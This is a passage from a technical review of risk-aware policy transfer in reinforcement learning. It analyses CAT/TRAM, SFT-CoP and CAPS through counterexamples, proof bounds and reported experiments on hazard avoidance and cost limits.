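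Occupancy risk, on the other hand, does not depend on how harm is spread over episodes. Suppose episodes last ten steps and two policies each spend 10% of all steps in a hazard. Policy 1 enters the hazard for one step in every episode, while Policy 2 stays in it throughout one episode in ten and avoids it in the rest. Any occupancy risk based on the share of steps spent in the hazard is the same for both policies.

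Which policy is safer depends on the kind of harm. If any contact breaks the robot, policy 1 breaks it in every episode and policy 2 in only 10% of them. If heat damages the robot only after several consecutive steps, only policy 2 damages it. With a reward of −1 per step in the hazard, the return variance is 0 for policy 1 and 9 for policy 2. Ranking by variance therefore makes policy 1 the safer one, which is wrong when a single contact breaks the robot.

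Discounting can also hide a late hazard. With $\gamma=0.9$, spending one step in a hazard after 50 steps adds only about 0.05% to the hazard share, so a barrier set at 0.1% would allow a policy that does this in every episode.

When any entry into the hazard counts as failure, the designer can add a marker to the state that records whether the agent has already entered. If only the first entry has a cost of 1, the expected undiscounted total cost equals the probability of failure in an episode. The source policies can ignore the marker, so they don't need retraining, and the agent can estimate their failure probabilities from stored episodes. A mixture's failure probability is the weighted average of these, so the linear program that chooses the mixture weights can limit it directly.

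## Adding a risk penalty at deployment without retraining

The full guarantee of Gimelfarb and colleagues' risk-aware GPI holds only if every source policy maximises the same risk-averse objective. But an operator may not know what the agent should avoid until just before deployment. Chehade and colleagues therefore train the source policies for expected return alone and account for risk only when the agent combines them. They published the method in 2024 as CAT (Caution-Aware Transfer) and rewrote it as TRAM in May 2026.

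### One penalty for each source policy

The method makes one change to GPI:

1. Train each source policy on its own reward, without regard to risk, and record where it goes.
2. When the target reward and the risk function $\rho$ arrive, compute $\rho_j=\rho(d^{\pi_j})$ for each source. This is an occupancy risk, such as the hazard barrier, and each source has a single number.
3. In each state, take the action with the highest score:

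$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\max_j\ \big[Q_T^{\pi_j}(s,a)-c\,\rho_j\big].$$

The weight $c\ge0$ sets how much return the agent will give up for lower risk. At $c=0$ the rule is ordinary GPI.

Suppose two sources reach the same goal. Source 1 crosses a hazard, spends 8% of its time there and has a value of 10 on the target. Source 2 mostly goes around the hazard, spends 2% of its time there and has a value of 9. With a barrier at 10%, the risk is the negative log of the gap between the barrier and the time spent in the hazard, which is $-\log0.02\approx3.91$ for source 1 and $-\log0.08\approx2.53$ for source 2. Each source's score is its value minus $c$ times its risk. At $c=1$ the scores at the start are 6.09 for source 1 and 6.47 for source 2, so the agent sets off along source 2's route, as it would for any $c$ above about 0.72.

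The penalty $c\rho_j$ doesn't depend on the state or the action, so it lowers all of a source's action values by the same amount. It can change which source the agent prefers, but not the ranking of actions within a source. The agent therefore makes the same choices at every $c$ if the library has only one source or if all its sources have equal risk.

Even when the risks differ, raising $c$ has a limited effect. Once $c$ is large enough, the agent considers only the least risky source policy. It then takes the action with the highest return, assuming it follows that policy afterwards. That policy may never take this action itself, and the action may lead directly into the hazard.

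The rule can also be too cautious. Once the agent has passed the hazard, source 1 may offer the best remaining route, with no danger ahead. At $c=1$, the hazard still lowers source 1's score by 1.39 relative to source 2's.

### What the proof bounds

The argument follows the GPI proof. Let $W(s,a)$ be the highest score that any source gives action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi$ be the stitched policy that the rule produces. Applying the Bellman operator of $\pi$ to $W$ gives, for every source $j$,

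$$(T^\pi W)(s,a)\ \ge\ Q_T^{\pi_j}(s,a)-\gamma c\,\rho_j\ \ge\ Q_T^{\pi_j}(s,a)-c\,\rho_j .$$

The second inequality requires $\rho_j\ge0$. The hazard barrier, per-step variance and KL divergence all meet this condition. Since the inequality holds for every source, $T^\pi W\ge W$, and applying the operator repeatedly yields

$$Q_T^\pi(s,a)\ \ge\ \max_j\big[Q_T^{\pi_j}(s,a)-c\,\rho_j\big].$$

The left side is the stitched policy's expected return. The operator adds up target rewards and contains no risk term, so the result gives no bound on the risk the policy actually takes.

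Combining this with the repaired mismatch bound, which counts reward differences along both the target-optimal path and the source's path, limits the loss of return:

$$Q_T^{\pi^*}(s,a)-Q_T^\pi(s,a)\ \le\ \min_j\Big[\Delta_{\pi^*}^{(T,j)}(s,a)+\Delta_{\pi_j}^{(T,j)}(s,a)+c\,\rho_j\Big].$$

Chehade and colleagues count only the first mismatch, which the earlier three-state counterexample rules out.

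Adding the same constant to every source's risk doesn't change the agent's choices, so we can tighten the penalty term by replacing $\rho_j$ with $\rho_j-\rho_{\min}$, where $\rho_{\min}$ is the lowest risk in the library. The original risks then no longer need to be non-negative. In the example at $c=1$, the guaranteed return from the start rises from 6.47 to 9. In general, the stitched policy earns at least as much as the least risky source for any $c$.

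The theorem in the 2024 version compares penalised values, meaning return minus $c$ times risk. It limits the shortfall to

$$\min_j\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\lVert r_T-r_j\rVert_\infty+(4L+K)\,c,$$

where $L$ is the risk function's Lipschitz constant and $K$ is the largest risk that any policy could have. The theorem covers realised risk only by allowing for the worst case, $K$. If the risk is simply the share of time in a hazard, then $L=1/2$ and $K=1$, so the allowance is $3c$, although the whole penalty can never exceed $c$. For the hazard barrier, neither $L$ nor $K$ is finite without a safety margin, so the theorem gives no limit. In the 2026 version, the lemma behind the main theorem again bounds only the return, and a separate result deals with realised risk.

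### Hazards that no source policy enters

A small change to the two-step example shows why the stored risks can be misleading. The target again gives a reward of 1 for playing $b$ in $s_A$, but doing so now also takes the agent into a hazard. The sources' own routes, aa and bb, avoid the hazard, so both sources have a hazard share of 0 and the same penalty.

Because the penalties are equal, they don't change the agent's choice of route. At every value of $c$ it takes route ab, as under ordinary GPI, and enters the hazard in every episode. With a barrier at 10%, each source has a risk of 2.3, while the stitched policy has infinite risk.

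To bound realised risk, Chehade and colleagues add a term for stitching mismatch, the distance between the stitched policy's occupancy measure and that of the sources it draws on. To write this out, let $\omega_j$ be the discounted share of steps on which source $j$ supplies the winning score. The sources' combined occupancy is then $d^\omega=\sum_j\omega_jd^{\pi_j}$. For a convex risk with Lipschitz constant $L$,

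$$\rho(d^\pi)\ \le\ \rho(d^\omega)+L\,\lVert d^\pi-d^\omega\rVert_1\ \le\ \sum_j\omega_j\rho_j+L\,\lVert d^\pi-d^\omega\rVert_1 .$$

The first inequality uses the Lipschitz property and the second uses convexity.

In the two-step example, the highest score at the start comes from source policy 2. In $s_A$, playing $b$ ends the episode with a reward of 1, so its score is the same under both sources. If the agent breaks this tie in favour of source policy 2, $d^\omega$ is the occupancy measure of route bb. Routes ab and bb share no state-action pair, so the mismatch is 2, the largest possible distance between two occupancy measures. The bound then allows a hazard share of up to 100%, while the actual share is 50%. Breaking the tie the other way lowers the mismatch to 1.5 and the bound to 75%, although the agent behaves identically.

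This bound can help explain a failure but is of little use for predicting one. Computing the mismatch requires the stitched policy's occupancy measure, and anyone who has that can compute the realised risk directly. An operator with a simulator is therefore better off running the stitched policy and measuring how often it enters the hazard, which takes time but no training. Without a simulator, the agent can follow one source policy for the whole episode, so that the mismatch is zero and the stored risk equals the realised risk. In the example, this avoids the hazard but earns no reward.

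### Whether risk-neutral sources make the best library

Chehade and colleagues argue that it is an advantage to train source policies without regard to risk. One reason is that the same library may have to serve targets with different hazards, or with none, and the designer can't train for a risk that nobody has described yet. They also argue that risk-neutral training produces a more varied set of policies than risk-averse training, which produces conservative ones.

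Their 2024 evidence for the second point comes from a grid world with two source tasks and a target task that adds a danger block. With sources trained by Gimelfarb and colleagues' method and combined using the same risk measure, the agent went in the wrong direction and failed 80% of the time. With ordinary GPI and no risk term, it found the goal but kept close to the block, and random moves made it fail about 15% of the time. This shows that risk-averse sources can transfer badly when the hazard moves. But the comparison also changed the rule for combining the sources, and it covers only one layout.

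The 2026 version presents the advantage as a theorem, assuming that the hull of the risk-neutral sources contains the hull of any library trained with risk in mind. If so, the best mixture of risk-neutral sources is at least as good as the best mixture from the risk-aware library for any objective, because a maximum over a larger set can't be lower. The theorem depends entirely on this assumption, which can fail even with a single source task.

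Suppose the only source task gives a reward of 1 for playing $a$ in $s_A$ and 0.9 for playing $b$ in $s_B$, and that being in $s_A$ is dangerous. Risk-neutral training produces route aa, while training with a strong enough risk penalty produces route bb. Each library holds one policy, so its hull is a single point, and neither hull contains the other. If the target has the same reward and the risk is the share of time in $s_A$, at $c=1$ route aa has a penalised value of $1-0.5=0.5$ and route bb has 0.9. The risk-neutral library contains only aa, so it can't produce the better route, bb, whatever the value of $c$.

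TRAM's scoring rule may also lead the agent off the safer policy's route. If the library holds only the policy that follows route bb, and that policy would play $a$ on reaching $s_A$, the rule assigns a value of 1 to going to $s_A$ and 0.9 to going to $s_B$. The penalty is the same for both actions, so the agent goes to $s_A$.

The assumption holds if the risk-neutral library has a policy at every corner of the occupancy polytope, because the library's hull is then the whole polytope. A library of five or ten policies will rarely come close to that. A designer who has some idea of the likely hazards can store both kinds of policy, since adding policies never shrinks the hull.

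### Experiments with CAT and TRAM

The main grid-world test in the 2024 version used three risk-neutral source policies, two of which crossed the danger block. The reward was 0.3 for entering an ordinary cell, −0.8 for entering the danger block and 10 for reaching the goal. Chehade and colleagues compared two penalties in the same rule, a hazard barrier set at 50% and the variance of the return. The barrier led to cautious routes in almost all of the ten target tasks. They list six tasks in which the variance penalty did not, and show the routes for these tasks but don't report failure rates.

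In a test on the simulated robot arm that Barreto and colleagues introduced, the agent had four source policies and one new target position. An episode failed if the tip of the arm entered a rectangular danger region that was absent during training. The risk penalty reduced the failure rate from 85% with ordinary GPI to 26%, but the arm ended slightly further from its target on average. With 100 runs per method, as in the 2024 version, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a large difference in failure rates. However, the result comes from a single target, and 26% is a high failure rate for anything that must avoid the region.

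The 2026 version adds tests in Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards. Over 1,000 episodes, the rate of barrier hits fell 58%, from 0.502 to 0.209. These results are compatible with the counterexample. When some sources pass through the hazard and others avoid it, the stored risk is informative, and the penalty steers the agent towards the safer ones. But the stored risk gives no information about danger on a route that only the stitched policy takes.

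The last experiment combined two 7-billion-parameter language models. A separate reward model supplied the target reward, and the risk was a measure similar to KL divergence from a safe reference model. GPT-4, rather than human raters, judged pairs of responses. The guarantees don't cover this experiment. If each model has a single risk value, as in the general rule, the penalty counts equally against that model at every token, even where its next word would be harmless.

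Chehade and colleagues acknowledge that they don't report error bars or confidence intervals across random seeds for every experiment. They did not release their code with the paper, but they describe the settings in enough detail for others to attempt a reimplementation.

### A penalty that depends on the state and action

An earlier method avoids the constant penalty. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, treat safety as a limit on an expected total, such as visits to a hazard. Their method, SFT-CoP, requires the cost of each step to be a weighted sum of the same features as the reward. The stored successor features then predict both. Let $Q_C^{\pi_i}(s,a)$ be the expected discounted cost of taking action $a$ and then following source $i$. Written in terms of costs, the rule is

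$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\max_i\ \big[Q_T^{\pi_i}(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_C^{\pi_i}(s,a)\big].$$

In the two-step example with the hazard, playing $a$ at the start and then following source policy 2 now scores $1-\lambda$, because the predicted cost includes the hazard on route ab. For any $\lambda$ above 1, the agent avoids the hazard.

For a fixed $\lambda$, the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost is just another reward function, so the ordinary GPI theorem applies to it. If $V$ is the expected return from some state and $C$ the expected cost, then for every source $i$

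$$V^\pi-\lambda C^\pi\ \ge\ V^{\pi_i}-\lambda C^{\pi_i},\qquad\text{so}\qquad C^\pi\ \le\ C^{\pi_i}+\frac{V^\pi-V^{\pi_i}}{\lambda}.$$

The stitched policy can therefore have a higher cost than a source policy only if it also earns at least $\lambda$ more reward for each extra unit of cost. This limits realised cost, which TRAM's proof doesn't do. But it requires the risk to be a sum of costs over steps, which rules out the barrier and KL divergence.

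### Finding the right penalty

The operator specifies a limit on cost, so the agent has to work out a suitable $\lambda$. Training on the target would reveal it but would defeat the purpose of transfer. Feng and colleagues estimate it from the source policies' predicted returns and costs:

1. Start with $\lambda=0$.
2. Find the source with the highest return minus $\lambda$ times its cost.
3. If that source exceeds the limit, raise $\lambda$. If it is below the limit, lower $\lambda$, but never below zero.
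4. Repeat from step 2 with gradually smaller changes.

The paper proves that if some mixture of sources stays within the limit, $\lambda$ converges to the penalty for the best such mixture. In the earlier constrained example, this is the penalty at which the two sources tied. The published formula for step 3 compares the limit with the source's return instead of its safety total, which appears to be a misprint.

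The estimate of $\lambda$ comes from the source hull, but the stitched policy can leave the hull. In the two-step example with a limit of 0.3 hazard entries per episode, both source policies have zero cost from the start state, so $\lambda$ stays at 0 and the agent plays $a$. If it keeps that estimate, it then plays $b$ and enters the hazard, just as TRAM does. If it estimates $\lambda$ again in $s_A$, where source policy 2 would enter the hazard, $\lambda$ rises to 1. At that value $a$ and $b$ tie, so the outcome depends on the tie-breaking rule.

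Feng and colleagues re-estimate $\lambda$ during the episode, usually at intervals to save computation. In their 2022 four-room experiments, less frequent estimates led to more failures, but still far fewer than a fixed $\lambda$ of 0 or 1.

Even with the exact $\lambda$, the agent can still exceed the limit. In the earlier constrained example, where at most 30% of episodes may pass through $s_A$, this $\lambda$ makes routes aa and bb tie. The best mixture takes route aa in 30% of episodes, but SFT-CoP chooses actions deterministically, so it passes through $s_A$ in every episode or in none, depending on how it breaks the tie.

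Their main theorem is consistent with this failure because it bounds return and penalty together, so a high return can offset a broken limit. The bound grows with the error in $\lambda$ and with the differences between source and target in reward weights and penalised cost weights. Feng and colleagues leave open whether a similar guarantee holds for stochastic policies.

SFT-CoP was tested in the four-room environment, on the robot arm and in a customised task from Safety Gym, a forerunner of Safety-Gymnasium. It generally had fewer failures than Gimelfarb and colleagues' method and than ordinary GPI with the cost included in its reward. When some objects gave a positive reward only 5% of the time, Gimelfarb and colleagues' agent avoided them because they increased the variance, while SFT-CoP collected them. When the hazards rarely caused harm, the two methods were about equally safe. All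 the agents kept learning during these tasks, so the results don't isolate the effect of combining stored policies.

### Checking each action against a limit

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024; presented at AAAI 2025) uses a filter instead of a penalty. Its method, CAPS, addresses a narrower problem than reward transfer, because the reward and the cost function stay the same and only the limit on total cost changes at deployment. For example, an agricultural drone may have to spray a field with whatever battery power it has that day.

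CAPS learns from recorded data. It trains one policy to maximise return, one to minimise cost and, optionally, others that weigh the two differently. It also learns $Q_C^{\text{safe}}(s,a)$, the expected remaining cost of taking action $a$ and then following the cost-minimising policy. With a limit $\kappa$, the agent does the following in each state:

1. Ask every stored policy for its action.
2. Discard each action for which the cost so far plus $Q_C^{\text{safe}}(s,a)$ exceeds $\kappa$.
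3. Take the remaining action with the highest estimated return.
4. If no action remains, take the one with the lowest $Q_C^{\text{safe}}(s,a)$.

In a deterministic environment with accurate costs, the filter keeps the agent within the limit if the limit is achievable at the start. An action passes the filter only if the agent could take it, then switch to the cost-minimising policy and stay within the limit. In the next state, that policy's action therefore passes too, so the agent always has a safe action available. GPI's predictions also assume that one policy takes over after the next action, but the agent doesn't have to follow that policy, as route ab showed.

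Random transitions weaken the argument. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference in minimum future cost between two states that the same action can lead to. With $t$ steps taken out of $T$, Chemingui and colleagues prove that the expected remaining cost is at most

$$\max\{\text{minimum possible cost},\ \kappa-\text{cost so far}\}+(T-t)\,\varepsilon .$$

The last term can be very large. Suppose the limit is 1 and a high-reward action has a 1% chance of incurring a cost of 100 and otherwise incurs none. Its expected cost is 1, so it passes the filter. The filter counts costs already incurred but not risks already taken, so if the accident doesn't happen, the cost so far is still 0 and the action passes again. Over 50 steps, the chance of the accident is about 39%, and the expected cost is about 39 instead of 1.

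Chemingui and colleagues tested CAPS on 38 simulated tasks covering robot movement, navigation and driving. They ran it with two underlying training algorithms, IQL and SAC+BC, and compared both versions with the constrained decision transformer (CDT), the only earlier method in the comparison that accepts a new limit without retraining. The table shows how many tasks each method completed within the limit. The higher limit in each row applies to the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

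| Cost limits | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 and 40 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 40 and 80 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

The main comparison averaged each task's results over three cost limits. CAPS stayed within the limit on 34 tasks with IQL and 30 with SAC+BC, while CDT did so on 19. Because of this averaging, a task could count as a success even if the agent broke the strictest limit. Safety also reduced the reward. In the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CAPS with IQL averaged a normalised reward of 0.36 and used 72% of the allowed cost, while CDT averaged 0.54 and used 166%. CAPS did almost as well with two policies as with four, and using eight improved the results little further.

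In an additional experiment that is particularly relevant to a library of source policies, the team replaced the cost estimates from training with separate estimates of each stored policy's own cost. These often put every action over the limit, so the agent kept choosing the least costly action and earned a low return. Replacing only the return estimates in this way did much less harm, probably because the agent only has to rank actions by return but must compare their costs with a fixed limit.

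The filter could be combined with GPI when the reward changes. The agent would choose one source policy as a fallback, use successor features to predict the fallback's cost after each action, and discard the actions predicted to break the limit. It would then apply GPI to the rest. In a deterministic environment, the argument for CAPS still holds as long as the fallback meets the limit from the start. The argument doesn't depend on the reward or require the fallback to have the lowest possible cost.

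In the two-step example, source policy 1 can be the fallback because it never enters the hazard. With a limit below 1, the agent still goes to $s_A$, where the filter discards $b$ and the agent plays $a$. With a limit of 1, the agent takes route ab and earns the reward. Chemingui and colleagues didn't test changes of reward. This combination would also need accurate cost estimates for a stored policy, and such estimates were the weak point in their additional experiment.
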